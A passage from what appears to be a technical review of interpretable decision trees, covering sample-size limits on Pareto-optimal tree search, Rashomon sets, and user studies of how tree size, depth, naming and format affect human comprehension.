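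Both programs measure accuracy on a sample, so a tree that is Pareto-optimal on the sample may not be Pareto-optimal for the black box as a whole. Torfah and colleagues chose their sample sizes with a formula that assumes one of the allowed diagrams matches the black box exactly. This assumption was false in their experiments, because an exact match would agree with the black box on every sample, and the best diagrams reached an accuracy of only 0.954 for the aircraft, 0.91 for the bank loans and 0.90 for the theorem prover.

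The bank loan example shows how this can happen. Most of the invented applicants under 30 were denied a loan, as were most of those aged 30 to 49 with a monthly income below $6,000. But the age predicate had cut-offs only at 35 and 60, so no diagram could treat a 32-year-old differently from a 25-year-old with the same income.

Torfah and colleagues also give a formula for the case where no diagram matches exactly. With 2 log(2N/δ)/ε² samples, where N is again the number of possible diagrams, the chosen diagram's accuracy is within ε of the best available with probability at least 1 − δ. By this formula, 333 samples guarantee only that the aircraft diagram's accuracy is within about 0.32 of the best. A tolerance of 0.05 would take about 14,000 samples.

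Joshi and colleagues allow a tree's measured accuracy to differ from its true accuracy by up to 0.25, and guarantee this with a probability of at least 90%. The differences between the trees are far smaller. The solver replaced an aircraft tree that had an accuracy of 0.916 with one that had 0.918 and the same explainability score. With about 435 samples, that means the new tree was right on one more sample than the old one. The solver was correct that the new tree did better on these samples, but that is no reason to expect it to do better on other flights.

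A tolerance of 0.25 is pessimistic because it has to cover every possible tree at once. For a single tree chosen in advance, 435 samples would normally give a margin of error of about 0.026. That is still about as wide as the ten-sample accuracy margin Joshi and colleagues use to define local optimality.

The user can improve on this with little computation. Once the search has produced a dozen trees, the user can run the black box on new inputs and measure all the trees again, without using the solver. About 31,000 new inputs would be enough to measure them all to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This would show which of the trees are really better, but not whether the search had missed a better one.

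### What if the explainability score is wrong?

Neither Torfah and colleagues nor Joshi and colleagues tested their trees on people. Their algorithms can show that no allowed tree has a higher explainability score without being less accurate on the sample. That helps a reader only if people find trees with higher scores easier to understand.

Domination depends only on which of two trees has the higher score, so doubling or squaring all the scores would leave the front unchanged. The differences between scores could therefore be meaningless as long as the order was right. An experiment to validate the score would only have to show that people do better with the higher-scoring tree of each pair.

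If the order is wrong, the front may omit the tree that a reader would like best. With the aircraft weights, for example, a tree with starting distance and time scores slightly higher than a tree with only clouds. If both were equally accurate, the first would dominate and the program would not show the clouds tree. A pilot who recognises clouds at a glance might well have preferred that tree, since it needs only one test.

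Showing users the whole front helps those who are unsure how much accuracy to give up, but not those whose judgment of which trees are clear differs from the score, because the same score was used to select every tree on the front.

### Keeping the near misses

Another option is to compute the whole Rashomon set of near-optimal trees and let people choose among them by their own standards. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, a program that finds the full set for small trees. TreeFARMS scores each tree by the usual weighted sum of errors and leaves.

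A Rashomon set can leave out trees that are on the Pareto front and include trees that are not. In the pruning example from the previous section, none of the five trees dominates another on errors and leaves. With α at 0.01, the lowest cost was 0.138, so a Rashomon set with a margin of 3% includes only trees with costs up to 0.142 and leaves out three of the five. But it would include another tree with four leaves and 101 errors, at a cost of 0.141, even though one of the five has four leaves and only 98 errors.

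These sets can be enormous. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, note that ten attributes and a depth of four can give more than 10^12 trees. Their program, SORTD, lists the trees from lowest to highest cost, so a user can stop after any number. For a given top predicate, the best tree combines the best left part with the best right part, and the next best tree replaces one of these parts with the second-best option for that side. If the left parts cost 0.10 and 0.40 and the right parts cost 0.10 and 0.32, the first three trees cost 0.20, 0.42 and 0.50.

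Arslan and colleagues then scored ten million of the listed trees on a second measure, the difference between two groups of people in how often the tree correctly gives a positive result. This gave them a Pareto front for accuracy and fairness among those trees. A user could do the same with the explainability score. The pilot could then change the weight for clouds and score the same trees again without a new search. Someone would still have to cut the list to a manageable length, which a Pareto front does well. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) compared collections of trees on predictive performance and on how little they changed with new data, and found an average of five Pareto-optimal trees and never more than nine.

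Computing Rashomon sets has become much faster. PRAXIS (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026, *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*) tests each predicate by quickly completing the tree below it, and discards the predicate if the completed tree scores too poorly. On a data set with 472 yes-or-no attributes, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTD took more than 34 hours. PRAXIS can miss trees, but where the full set was available for comparison, it found at least 98% of its trees on average.

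All these programs depend on the thresholds they are given. In *ArborEnum*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) searched over all the thresholds of a numerical attribute and found that using only a few can miss many good trees and even important attributes. Joshi and colleagues divided every numerical attribute into three equal ranges, so a tree that is Pareto-optimal in their experiments could be less accurate than one of the same size with a better-placed threshold.

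## Do people follow smaller trees better?

Several researchers have tested whether size, the main component of the explainability score, affects how well people understand a tree. They measure how accurately and quickly people answer questions about a tree, and how difficult people say it is. These measures can give conflicting results, and the effect of size depends on what the reader is trying to find out.

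### Ninety-eight questions about animals

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey that varied the shape of trees one property at a time. The 11 trees sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals, birds and insects, by attributes like feathers, milk and number of legs. They had 3 to 11 leaves, depths of 2 to 7, and two to four branches at each predicate. To get predicates with more than two branches, the researchers combined simpler ones. For example, "aquatic" and "breathes" became a single predicate with three answers: aquatic without breathing, aquatic and breathing, and terrestrial.

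Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered all 98 questions and the other 17 did only the first task. They were researchers at an institute in Slovenia and staff and students of informatics at a Croatian university. Each person answered questions about trees of every shape, in varying order, so the researchers could compare people's results with their own results on other trees. Seventy-nine of the questions belonged to four tasks:

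| Task | What the respondent had to do | Questions | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of a given animal | 30 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Say which attribute values would have to change, or stay the same, to put the animal in another class | 18 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 23 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
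| Discover | Find the property that makes a few members of a class unusual, such as birds that can't fly | 8 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Response time depended most on *question depth*, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader must consult to answer the question. In the aircraft tree, a question about a plane 0.3 metres from the centreline has a depth of one, and one about a plane 1.2 metres away has a depth of two. Both questions use the same tree, so no measure of the whole tree can capture the difference.

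For the classify task, Piltaver and colleagues made 18 comparisons in which only the question depth changed. Deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of them, and respondents rated them significantly harder in 16. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but only if the question was not trivial, because a reader who finds the answer near the top has no reason to look at the rest of the tree. The number of leaves came closer to question depth in importance when people validated a statement or looked for something unusual, because both tasks involve more than one path.

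The results for the explain task need some caution because part of the extra time went on clicking. Respondents had to click once for each level of question depth, while in the other tasks one click was enough at any depth.

The shape of the tree had little effect on whether people answered correctly. In the classify task, mistakes were about as common on hard questions as on easy ones, which suggests they were slips. In the other tasks, people got fewer deep questions right, but the differences were not statistically significant. These results don't rule out an effect of size on correctness, because with 97.6% of answers right there was almost no room for a smaller tree to improve the results, and these respondents could make up for a harder tree by taking longer.

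When a statement in the validate task contained a negation, people took longer, found the question harder and made more mistakes. This effect was larger than that of any property of the tree, including extra depth, leaves or branches. Piltaver and colleagues therefore recommend avoiding negations in the tree itself, but a program that only counts nodes does not take them into account.

### What people say about whole trees

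Respondents also rated each of the 11 trees on a scale from 1 (very easy to comprehend) to 5 (very difficult). Piltaver and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the average ratings and each of several measures. A correlation of 1 would mean the ratings rose in exact proportion to the measure.

| Measure | Correlation with average difficulty rating |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
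| Sum of branching factors, weighted by share of cases | 0.94 |
| Sum of branching factors, unweighted | 0.90 |
| Number of nodes, including leaves | 0.88 |
| Sum of leaf depths, unweighted | 0.74 |
| Depth of the tree | 0.57 |
| Branching factor | 0.17 |

The two sums are the researchers' own proposals. If each leaf ℓ has a weight w(ℓ) and a depth d(ℓ), the sum of leaf depths is

c₁ = Σ w(ℓ) · d(ℓ)

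For the sum of branching factors, each predicate on the path counts as its number of branches, b, instead of as one:

c₂ = Σ w(ℓ) · (sum of b over the predicates on the path to ℓ)

In the aircraft tree, the distance predicate has three branches and the time predicate has two. With every leaf weighted 1, c₁ is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 and c₂ is 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 = 16. If each leaf is instead weighted by the share of cases that reach it, c₁ becomes the expected depth, and c₂ becomes the expected total number of branches a reader has to choose among to reach a prediction. In a tree with only yes-or-no predicates, c₂ is always twice c₁, so the two measures rank such trees identically. The higher correlation for c₂ must come from the trees with predicates that have more than two branches.

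Neither sum matched the ratings as well as a plain count of leaves. The sums do let the user choose the weights, for instance to favour trees that give short rules for an important class. Eleven trees are too few to rank the leading measures. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.89 to 0.99 for the leaf count and about 0.65 to 0.97 for unweighted c₂. For depth, it runs from just below zero to 0.87, so the data are only weak evidence that deeper trees got worse ratings.

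The ratings also give some reason to count leaves instead of nodes. A tree with nine leaves has 17 nodes if every predicate has two branches, but only 13 if every predicate has three, so a node count favours the wider tree. With equal weights, the explainability score favours it even more strongly, because it has four internal nodes and the binary tree has eight. When respondents compared two trees like these side by side, 42% saw at most a slight difference, and the rest split evenly between the binary tree and the wider one.

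Depth made little difference to how comprehensible respondents found a tree when the number of leaves was fixed. Respondents compared two trees, each with nine leaves and three branches per predicate, one of depth two and the other of depth four. On a scale where 3 meant "much more comprehensible", the average preference was 0.15.

The correlation of 0.97 applies only to average difficulty ratings, and individual ratings often differed from the average by up to a point. In the same survey, the number of leaves had no reliable effect on whether people answered correctly. Leaf count is therefore a much better predictor of how difficult people will say a small tree is than of whether they will read it correctly.

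### Names, layout and drawing style

Some of the side-by-side comparisons kept the tree the same and changed only its appearance. The survey normally used the drawing style of Orange, a data-mining program that colours the nodes and adds a pie chart of the classes at each one. Here is how strongly people preferred one version over the other, again on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 3:

| Preferred version | Alternative | Average preference |
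|---|---|---|
| Orange diagram | Indented plain text | 2.31 |
| Tree with 4 leaves | Tree with 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names for attributes and classes | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Orange diagram | Plainer diagram from another program, Weka | 1.1 |
| Shallower parts on the left | Random order | 0.56 |

Drawing the tree as a diagram instead of text made more difference to people than cutting the leaves from ten to four. However, each comparison had only one question, and by then respondents had spent most of the survey looking at Orange diagrams. Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased people towards the familiar style. Almost half of the respondents also saw no difference between the two layouts.

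These results come from people with unusual advantages, since they knew the animals and most had taken at least an introductory course in data mining. Training mattered even within this group. Experts got 96% of the explain questions right and students 83%, while in the discover task experts got 89% and students 64%. No tree's average rating reached "difficult", and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to large trees.

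### Trees, tables and lists of rules

An earlier survey, by Allahyari and Lavesson in 2011, collected only opinions. Fifty students compared pairs of models produced by three tree-building algorithms and three rule-building ones. They found the trees more understandable than the rules. Simpler models also tended to get better ratings, but Allahyari and Lavesson could establish this for only one of their two data sets.

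In the same year, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with rules and decision tables, and measured performance as well as opinion. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers recorded their answers, speed and confidence. The students did best with "single-hit" tables, in which exactly one entry applies to each case. A decision tree converts to such a table with one entry per leaf, so a count of rules would give the two formats the same score. The students' results suggest that trees may not be the best format for beginners, even though Allahyari and Lavesson's students preferred them to rules.

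In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how many seconds different kinds of complexity add to the time people take to answer questions about a model. The models were rule sets, which are collections of separate if-then rules. They covered the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants predicted the model's recommendation, checked a suggested recommendation, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would affect the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and did not take unusually long over any answer.

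| Change | Extra seconds, medical version | Extra seconds, food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each rule's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of a relevant fact | 1.9 | 0.9 |

An intermediate concept is a combination of facts that the rules use as a unit. Adding one slowed people down as much as adding five or six rules. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the full combination appeared each time than when the rules used a name defined elsewhere, even though using the name made the rules shorter. Repetition had no statistically significant effect in either version, and the two effects of model size were significant in only one.

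Lage and colleagues found that the type of question mattered just as much as the model. In their experiment on model size, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed fact than to predict a recommendation. Going from two rules to ten added only eight or nine seconds.

A reader of a rule set may have to scan every rule to find the one that applies, but a reader of a tree can follow the branches straight to it. The estimate of about one second per rule is therefore probably too high for someone who uses a tree to classify a case, though it may be closer for someone who has to search the whole tree.

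As in the animal survey, complexity had no significant effect on how many answers were correct. Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the effects appeared in response time instead. They had also excluded most of the people who found such rules difficult.

### Readers without training

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 1,000 people, who did make more mistakes with more complex models. Each participant worked out a model's output for one case and then for a slightly altered version of it. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions (which add up weighted attributes) and small neural networks, all trained on meaningless artificial numbers. The researchers measured complexity by counting the operations a computer performs to classify the case.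 People also took longer as this count rose.

For a tree, the number of operations depends only on the length of the path to the leaf. Each predicate takes three operations (looking up a value, checking whether the node is a leaf, and choosing a branch), and there are two more at the end, so a leaf at depth d takes 3d + 2. In the example Friedler and colleagues give, a leaf at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one at depth 10 takes 32. Counting only the path fits the animal survey, where question depth mattered more than the number of leaves. Mistakes may have become more common in this study because the paths could be longer than any in the animal survey and the predicates compared numbers with thresholds.

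A more recent experiment tested people on trees they could see and trees they had to remember. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used trees of depth two and three as surrogates for neural networks that classified wine or mushrooms. They replaced labels such as "edible" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people could not rely on prior knowledge. One comparison group saw a table of weights to multiply by the attribute values and add up, and another saw a mixture of tree and weights. The analysis covers 340 participants and excludes 300 others who failed a comprehension check.

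People who could see the tree predicted the neural network's output correctly in 78.7% of the mushroom cases and 74.8% of the wine cases. Guessing would have given 50%. Following the tree perfectly would have given 90%, because the researchers chose cases so that the tree agreed with the network on 90% of them. Untrained readers therefore fell 11 to 15 points short of that 90% with trees of at most eight leaves, while the trained respondents in the animal survey classified animals with almost no mistakes using trees of up to about ten leaves.

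When people had to work from memory, accuracy with the tree dropped to 63.9% for both wine and mushrooms, but accuracy with the table of weights showed no such drop. For wine, people who had learned the weights reached 72.3% from memory, significantly more than those who had learned the tree. For mushrooms, people who could see the explanation were 13 points more accurate with the tree than with the weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this partly to interactions between the mushroom attributes, which a sum of weights captures poorly.

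People's accuracy did not differ significantly between trees of depth two and depth three. This is weak evidence against an effect of size, because the trees differed by only one level and each depth was shown to a different group of people, and the groups could be as small as 20. The result suggests that shrinking an already very small tree helps little.

### How people read a tree, step by step

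Bin Rawshan and colleagues first watched 24 students use the explanations while thinking aloud. To predict an output, they started at the top of the tree, compared the attribute with its threshold, followed the matching branch and repeated this until they reached a leaf. When they couldn't see the tree, they tried to do the same from memory, and some got lost. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72.

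The students used less careful methods when they had to flip the output by changing one attribute. Some always changed the attribute at the top of the tree, some changed the last one on the path, and some repeated what they had done on an earlier case. In the main study, people who had learned the wine tree succeeded at this task in only 26.8% of cases, compared with 43.6% for those who had learned the weights.

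The researchers turned these observations into a computer model of a reader, CoXAM. It stores a tree in memory as small pieces: the attribute at each node, its threshold, where each branch leads, and the class at each leaf. To recall a path with d predicates, it needs three pieces for each predicate and one for the leaf, or 3d + 1 in all. That is seven pieces at depth two and ten at depth three. Whether it can recall a piece depends on the piece's *activation*:

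A = ln(Σ 1/√t) − mismatches + noise

Here t is the number of seconds since each earlier use of the piece, and mismatches are details that don't fit what the reader is trying to recall. Recall fails if A is below a threshold that varies between people. Suppose a reader used the top predicate 16, 32, 48 and 64 seconds ago, but used a predicate on a rare branch only once, 64 seconds ago. Ignoring mismatches and noise, their activations are −0.36 and −2.08, so the reader is more likely to forget the predicate on the rare branch. For someone working from memory, a predicate that few cases reach is therefore less of a burden in most cases but harder to recall when needed.

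CoXAM also chooses a reading strategy by weighing the chance of being right against the time it takes. After the researchers fitted it to each participant, its average accuracy in predicting outputs correlated at 0.91 with people's accuracy across 12 conditions. For changing an attribute, the correlation was 0.72. The model estimates that people who had learned a tree repeated an earlier change in about 43% of those cases, which was fast but rarely worked.

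These figures show how well CoXAM fits the people whose answers the researchers used to adjust it. For the mushroom tree, a much simpler model, which assumes that people follow the tree and occasionally make mistakes, did almost as well. It scored slightly better than CoXAM on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

CoXAM would also need changes before anyone used it to compare trees of different depths. It treats a choice as easier when the case's values are far from the thresholds, and it adds up these distances along the path. So, apart from the time needed to read it, an extra predicate in the model can only make the final choice faster and more certain. The response times in the animal survey suggest the opposite.

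### When ratings and answers disagree

In the animal survey and the alien experiments, people's difficulty ratings roughly followed their response times. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) found a case where ratings stayed level while mistakes increased. To test written explanations of trees that predicted coronary heart disease, they recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 49.

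A *local* explanation gave only the rule that applied to one patient. A *global* explanation listed all the tree's rules for high risk and then named the one that applied. Each type came in an easy version, from a tree with six leaves, and a hard version, from a tree with nine or ten. After reading an explanation, participants picked out the attributes the model used. They also rated statements such as "I understand how the model would behave for another patient". The table gives the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of attributes people got wrong.

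| Explanation | Leaves in the tree | Rated understanding | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, easy | 6 | 0.71 | 7% |
| Local, hard | 9 | 0.67 | 13% |
| Global, easy | 6 | 0.72 | 19% |
| Global, hard | 10 | 0.74 | 30% |

The explanation with the most errors had the highest rating. Errors differed between easy and hard versions, and between local and global ones, and all of these differences were statistically significant. None of the differences in rated understanding were. People noticed that the global explanations were wordier, but many preferred them anyway. Sivaprasad and colleagues identified one group of 11 participants who favoured local explanations and two groups, totalling 38, who favoured global ones.

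The versions differed in more than size. The hard explanations included facts that seemed to contradict the prediction, introduced by "even if". For example, a patient might be at high risk because of weight and alcohol, "even if" not a heavy smoker. About half or more of the participants left out the attribute after "even if", although the tree had tested it. Many also confused the different kinds of cholesterol. The error rate for the global explanations may also be too high, because the correct answer was every attribute in the tree. Someone who picked only the attributes in the patient's own rule would have made several "errors" despite understanding the prediction.

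Even so, people can rate an explanation highly without understanding it well. The participants identified the attributes in one explanation least well, yet after reading it they agreed most strongly that they could predict the model's behaviour for other patients. A researcher who collected only ratings would have concluded that the ten-leaf tree was as easy to understand as the six-leaf one.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) presents a method for building surrogates of AI agents that play video games. Fifty people looked at one surrogate tree for Ms. Pac-Man, worked out which move it would make in four situations, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust. But the study tested only one tree, so it can't show whether a smaller or larger one would have done better, and people can trust a tree they have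 misread.

The tree would have been hard to judge because its attributes are numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, with names like "feature 13" and no known meaning. In the published materials, the tree's top predicate tests feature 13, but the four questions list values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so a reader could not tell which branch to take first.

### Predicting comprehension from the tree

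Researchers can learn from readers which trees are easy to understand, instead of choosing a measure of size in advance. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) used trees to teach people to recognise which patients with suspected cancer needed further tests. They had to choose how many rules to teach, since more rules convey more knowledge but can overload the learner. They found that comprehension was correlated with characteristics of the tree, so they trained a machine learning model to predict how well people would understand a given tree, and used it to pick the best one.

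They then tried the model on a different subject, Crohn's disease, and people's understanding and classification improved significantly. Piltaver and colleagues' two formulas have not had a test like this, because the ratings that support them come from the same survey in which Piltaver and colleagues proposed them. How well people classify patients is also a more useful measure than a rating, because the aim was for people to classify patients well themselves. But a model trained on learners may not suit an auditor who has the tree on paper and wants to check every rule.

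### Which measure suits which task?

The experiments support different measures for different readers:

| What the reader does | Most suitable measure | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies cases with the tree in view | Depth of the case's leaf, or expected depth over many cases | Good: response times in the animal survey, and the link between operations and mistakes |
| Checks a statement about one class | Question depth, then number of leaves | Fair: response times in the animal survey |
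| Reviews the whole tree or looks for something unusual | Number of leaves | Fair: strong for ratings, weak for correct answers |
| Uses the tree from memory | Not settled | Recall is clearly harder than reading, but depths of two and three gave similar results |
| Receives one written rule | Explanation size | Untested |

Explanation size, the number of distinct attributes in a rule, has the least direct evidence. Readers of the alien rule sets took little extra time when a fact was repeated, which slightly supports this measure, but the repetitions were spread over separate rules. Researchers could test it properly by giving people pairs of rules with the same number of conditions, where one rule uses a single attribute several times and the other uses several attributes once each.

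The depth of the whole tree, which many training programs limit, is a poor guide to how hard people find the tree. Whole-tree depth still caps question depth, but expected depth is the better target for routine cases. Piltaver and colleagues likewise recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the top and the rest in deeper leaves.

With equal weights and yes-or-no predicates, the explainability score ranks trees in the same order as a leaf count, so it suits someone who must review a whole tree. It is much less suitable for choosing a tree that staff will use to look up one case at a time. The animal survey also covered only small trees, with at most 11 leaves.

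## What does size miss about how people read a tree?

Two trees with the same number of leaves can differ greatly in how hard they are to read. One might test age and income, while the other tests an electrocardiogram reading and a sensor code. Piltaver and colleagues' respondents preferred a tree with meaningful names to the same tree with meaningless ones, but that preference doesn't show that people read the tree any better. To take meaning into account during training, an algorithm also needs advance information about which attributes people will understand.

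### Attributes people understand

In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) adapted Trepan, an older algorithm that builds surrogate trees by using a black-box model to label examples. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, uses an *ontology*, a formal description of a subject that records which concepts are kinds of which others. It favours attributes that correspond to general concepts, on the assumption that people understand these more easily than specific ones.

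The program first calculates how specific an attribute X is:

IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts under X) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

The count under X includes X itself and an empty concept at the bottom of every ontology. In a small example about loans, the ontology has 13 concepts. "Loan applicant" has only the empty concept under it, so its count is 2 and its IC is 0.73. "Gender" also has "male" and "female" under it, so its count is 4 and its IC is 0.46.

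Trepan normally picks the predicate with the highest *information gain*, which measures how much a predicate reduces uncertainty about the class. Trepan Reloaded multiplies this gain by 1 − IC. Gender therefore keeps 54% of its gain and "loan applicant" keeps 27%, so the more specific attribute has to be twice as informative to be chosen. An attribute missing from the ontology has its gain set to zero, so the tree never tests it. The ontology thus supplies the weights that users have to choose themselves in the explainability score.

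Confalonieri and colleagues built trees for two neural networks, one for loan decisions and one for heart disease. For each network they made small, medium and large trees, with up to 10, 20 and 30 internal nodes, both with and without the ontology. The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Each participant saw trees for only one network and didn't know which trees used the ontology.

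| Task | Correct, without ontology | Correct, with ontology | Mean time, without | Mean time, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement about the tree | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Say how someone could change a decision | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

People also rated the ontology trees as more understandable. These trees were slightly smaller, but their smaller size doesn't explain the result for the first two tasks, because the ontology still had a significant effect when the analysis included size as a separate variable. Fidelity fell only a little, from 92.8% to 92.6% for loans and from 89.2% to 88.2% for heart disease.

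The study compared only six pairs of trees, so some of the benefit may come from those particular trees rather than from general concepts. The IC formula also depends on how the ontology is written. If its author lists ten kinds of chest pain and no kinds of blood pressure, chest pain counts as the more general concept, even though patients may understand both equally well.

A more serious problem is that the reader may misunderstand the black box. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded could not test either. It put gender at the top of the small loan tree partly because gender is a general concept. An applicant could easily follow that tree and conclude that the network ignores credit history. High fidelity doesn't rule out this mistake, because fidelity only measures how well the tree's outputs match the network's.

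### Agreement with what people know

A tree can use familiar attributes and still make predictions that nobody would accept. Alex Freitas (2014), in *Comprehensible Classification Models*, discusses the drawbacks of using size as the only criterion for comprehensibility. Freitas also discusses *monotonicity constraints*, which require a prediction to move in the expected direction, or stay the same, when an attribute changes. Here is an invented loan tree that breaks such a constraint:

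- Applicant over 40?
  - no: monthly income over $3,000?
    - yes: **approve**
    - no: **deny**
  - yes: monthly income over $5,000?
    - yes: **deny**
    - no: **approve**

An applicant aged 50 who gets a raise from $4,500 to $5,500 loses the loan. Swapping the tree's last two outcomes fixes this, but both versions have three internal nodes, four leaves and a depth of two. They also test the same attributes, so their explanation sizes and explainability scores are equal. If they were equally accurate on a small sample, a search would rank the sensible tree no higher than the other.

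Formally, let f(x) be 1 for "approve" and 0 for "deny". The constraint is that f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in income and x′ has the higher income. A program can check this by testing whether a raise alone could move someone from any "approve" leaf to any "deny" leaf.

The constraint makes sense only for attributes whose effect has a known direction. The aircraft tree satisfies it for distance, since moving a plane farther from the centreline never turns an alert off. The tree violates it for time of day, because the alert is on before 8 am, off until noon and then on again, but there was no reason to expect a later hour to be riskier.

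A search can combine size-based scores with such constraints by excluding every tree that breaks one and then looking for the smallest remaining tree. This works well for a tree that will make the decisions itself, but for a surrogate it could hide what the reader needs to see. The surrogate for the diabetes forest was useful because it showed that a fungal nail infection seemed to lower the risk. A constraint that extra diagnoses must never lower the risk would have removed this pattern from the tree even though the forest still had it.

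People's expectations can also be a worse guide than the data. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people at a university to write trees that predicted income, house prices and heart disease. Participants received a ready-made set of rules as background and could see their own tree's accuracy as they worked. Most preferred to follow their own reasoning, even though the ready-made rules were more accurate. One said that focusing on accuracy made her use less logic. A score that rewarded agreement with the reader would therefore sometimes favour a less accurate tree, as a score that rewards small trees does.

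### Trees with too little in them

The explainability score is highest for a tree with no predicates, which leaves the whole node budget unused and gives every case the same class. The search would select this tree if it didn't also reward accuracy.

In *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) obtained a tree that contained very little information. They trained neural networks with a penalty that removes most connections and makes the remaining ones respond to different attributes, so that small trees can imitate the networks closely. One of their data sets describes 8,124 mushrooms by 22 attributes and labels each as edible or poisonous. With one setting of the penalty, the surrogate tree had an average path length of 1 and tested only whether a mushroom had no odour. It therefore treated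 a mushroom that smelled of almonds the same as one that smelled foul.

Another mushroom tree had an average path length of 6.1. Schaaf and colleagues found it clear and concise, and it showed which combinations of attributes led to each prediction. They concluded that the one-predicate tree was too simple to give any meaningful information about the network as a whole. They based this judgment on looking at the two trees themselves, and recommended testing it on users.

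Their conclusion may underrate the small tree, because the two trees describe different networks. The penalty simplifies the network as well as the tree, so the network behind the small tree may have relied on little except odour. In other mushroom runs with a strong penalty, trees with an average path length of 1.4 agreed with their networks on almost every test case. If the same was true here, the small tree described a crude network almost completely. Finding out that the network uses only odour would be very useful to someone checking it, but not to someone hoping to learn about mushrooms.

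Accuracy gives some protection against empty trees, but it fails when one class is rare. If 2% of patients are at high risk, a tree that labels everyone "low risk" is 98% accurate. A five-predicate tree that finds half of the high-risk patients and raises no false alarms is 99% accurate. Both could be Pareto-optimal, and a user who looked only at accuracy and size might choose the first, even though it finds no high-risk patients.

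Some readers notice when an explanation gives too little detail. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people with no technical knowledge of AI about mock-ups of 12 kinds of explanation. One participant complained that a short rule for recognising a bird could apply to many other birds. Another, shown a tree that estimated house prices from two attributes, wanted to click on a branch to add more attributes because the final price range was too wide.

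### The same model in another form

A doctor might refer a patient who has at least two of three symptoms: fever, cough and rash. This policy can take several forms:

- **Rules joined by "or":** refer if the patient has fever and a cough, or fever and a rash, or a cough and a rash.
- **A score:** give one point for each symptom and refer at two points.
- **A decision tree:** test the symptoms one after another, which takes five internal nodes and six leaves.

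All three give the same answer for every patient. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman tested whether people use such equivalent forms in the same way. In a controlled experiment, they presented one model either as rules joined by "or", known as *disjunctive normal form*, or as a score. People relied more on the model when they saw the score, but also made more serious errors.

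Skirzynski and colleagues then made the score look more complicated by using coefficients that were not whole numbers. In the example above, each symptom could be worth 1.37 points, with referral at 2.74. People then behaved much as they did with the rules. The new numbers change neither the decisions nor the number of terms, so counting the model's parts would miss whatever changed people's behaviour.

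Neither form was a tree, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about trees, although any tree with two classes can be converted to the first form by joining its rules for one class with "or". Jin and colleagues' interviews provide more direct evidence. Many participants noticed that the rule and the tree gave basically the same information. Some liked the rule's wording because it resembled a human explanation, and several thought a tree would be hard to explain to their families.

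Size-based scores only rank trees against other trees, so every candidate has the same form as long as everyone sees the same style of drawing. But a tree's thresholds can be awkward, just as coefficients can. "Age over 60?" and "age over 59.37?" both count as one predicate, though the second may look harder or more scientific to a reader. An experiment could test this by rounding a tree's thresholds wherever doing so changes no predictions.

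### Readers who are new to trees

Some of the people Jin and colleagues interviewed found a tree with only two attributes and two levels confusing, complicated, or too full of information. One participant suggested hiding it behind an icon because it was more like a program. Others liked the tree. One called it the most logical explanation, and another said it showed how the AI thinks.

These were opinions about mock-ups with made-up content, so they don't show how often people misread the tree. The complaints Jin and colleagues quote came from a task about recognising birds in photographs. Quite a few participants in the image tasks ignored the structure of the diagram and looked only at the highlighted parts of the picture, so a tree may suit a table of numbers better than a photograph.

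Even so, it would be hard to help these readers by removing more nodes. The participants suggested showing only the main branches at first, with details on demand, and highlighting the branch that applies to the reader's case. Many were already looking for that branch. Highlighting it means they only have to read one path, but it doesn't change the tree, so every size-based score stays the same.

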